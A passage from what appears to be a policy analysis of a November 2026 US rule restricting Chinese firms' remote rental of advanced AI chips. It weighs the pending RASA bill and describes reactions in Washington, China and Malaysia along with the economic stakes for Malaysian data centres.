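| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people connected with the listed places | Companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau |
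| Service | Any network access, apparently including finished software | Infrastructure as a service | Remote supply of more than 12,000,000 TPP |

The rule also controls shipments to Malaysia and four other countries even when no Chinese company will use the chips. That control exempts chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, subject to reporting.

IAPS objects to the Senate's limit to infrastructure because a developer can also train a model on a managed platform, where the provider sets up the machines and the customer supplies data and code. If BIS could regulate only infrastructure, Aolani might take ByteDance's rental outside the law by putting management software between ByteDance's engineers and the racks, even though the chips, the customer and the resulting model would be the same. IAPS therefore proposes adding platform services, including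 any managed service for developing, training, adjusting or operating an AI model, while keeping the Senate's limit to items on the Commerce Control List.

The objection is convincing, since the bill's purpose is to control what people can do with the chips. Extending the bill further, to software as a service, raises a different issue, because this includes typing a question into a chatbot. IAPS thinks the House text appears to cover such services and would give BIS clear authority over foreign access to American AI models.

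BIS may already want authority over foreigners' use of AI models. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter used military-intelligence controls and did not make clear whether using a model over the internet counted as an export. Anthropic shut off access. IAPS does not conclude that Congress should leave software out, and suggests that a careful law could limit what the government now does with powers meant for other purposes. Still, a senator who wants to stop ByteDance renting B200s may object to the House definition because it is broad enough to give BIS authority over every foreigner's use of a chatbot.

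An earlier version of RASA stalled in the Senate in 2024. In July 2026 Freshfields gave the present bill a "meaningful chance" of passing, either on its own or as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, dates from June 2026.

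### What a statute would add to the November rule

RASA's clearest benefit would be to give BIS authority over chips that have already arrived. BIS has told data centres with large Chinese tenants to get a licence by 17 February 2027, but it is doubtful whether the existing act lets it punish Aolani merely for keeping ByteDance connected. Under RASA, BIS could require a licence for the access itself, even if no hardware moved or changed use.

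RASA is also meant to bring access to computers hosted in the United States under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its control applies to exports, reexports and transfers to overseas data centres, so it does not stop ByteDance from renting chips that stay in Virginia. Until RASA covers such chips, the bureau's rule may give Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States. They would keep much of their computing power, but US authorities could more easily watch them and cut them off.

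Even if Congress passed RASA, BIS would find it hard to collect a fine from a Singapore company with no American assets, and its main threat would still be to stop the supply of new chips. RASA also leaves the decision to regulate with BIS, so its effect would depend on officials being willing to use it.

A narrow statute could even make the November rule harder to defend. The rule concerns how much computing power a data centre supplies, so moving ByteDance to a managed platform would not take Aolani outside it. If Congress then passed the Senate text unchanged, a company fighting the rule could argue that lawmakers had considered how far to regulate cloud services and chosen to cover only infrastructure. BIS would answer that it was regulating chip shipments, which it could already do, but that argument is much weaker for racks already running than for new ones.

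### Reactions in Washington

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls the rule an important step in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He says that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", but BIS can still license chips for a data centre with Chinese tenants.

The administration was divided. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites Axios reporting that the Commerce Department had delayed action for a year, although the Treasury pressed for it and Trump approved it three times. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly feared that limits would increase trade tensions with China. Unlike Nvidia's objection, this one would apply even if renting earned American companies nothing. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire,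 the former official who had criticised BIS over sales to Chinese subsidiaries, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". McGuire inferred this from the press release's account of who wrote the rule.

The dispute inside the administration matters for companies like Aolani because BIS will now decide which of the rule's terms to interpret strictly, and it is part of the department that reportedly opposed the rule. In late November, Nvidia and its partners were reportedly still working out how to comply.

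### Reactions in China and Malaysia

China's response gives some support to Lutnick's fear. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry said that the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times carried the statement in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not specify the countermeasures. It also called for consultation, so China may have meant the threat partly as a bargaining position before Trump and Xi Jinping met that week.

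The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The jurisdiction complaint deserves an answer, because the United States is interfering in a contract between a Singaporean and a Chinese company for services in Malaysia. BIS can reply that it controls only chips made with American technology, which nobody has to buy. That reply would be weaker if BIS used RASA to regulate the contract directly.

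Malaysia has chosen to cooperate while asking for details. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would seek clarification on licensing and on services that data centres provide to third parties, AsiaOne reports. He said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that data-centre tenants had violated US rules by trading or re-exporting chips, and could not "simply accuse" companies without it.

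Malaysia may soon be able to gather more evidence of its own. On 12 November, before BIS published the rule, Johari said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The July 2025 permit requirement applies when chips leave the country. A monitoring law could also help the authorities check whether the chips are still there and, depending on how parliament writes it, who is using them. That would make it easier to detect smuggling, and perhaps to enforce an American control on renting, though Malaysia has not said it would restrict Chinese tenants itself.

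The economic stakes for Malaysia are high. Mustaffa reports that data-centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion ringgit, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. Tan notes that only 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were operating in November. The other 62 probably face the greatest risk, because many still need chips. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry was already facing questions about financing and returns.

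Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the American measures would reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centres across Southeast Asia. Ong expected Malaysia to suffer most, but Thailand and Indonesia to be affected too, according to 박지은 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*. A source in Shanghai who once managed a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity that operators have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The source explained that operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese customers.

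Half is close to a worst case, since it assumes that almost all the Chinese demand disappears and nobody replaces it. BIS may grant some licences, and American companies can still bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence if the customers are from outside China. Industry sources also told Mustaffa that the damage would be uneven, because Malaysian data centres run cloud services for social media and online shopping as well as AI. The social media and shopping services use many ordinary processors that the rule does not cover.
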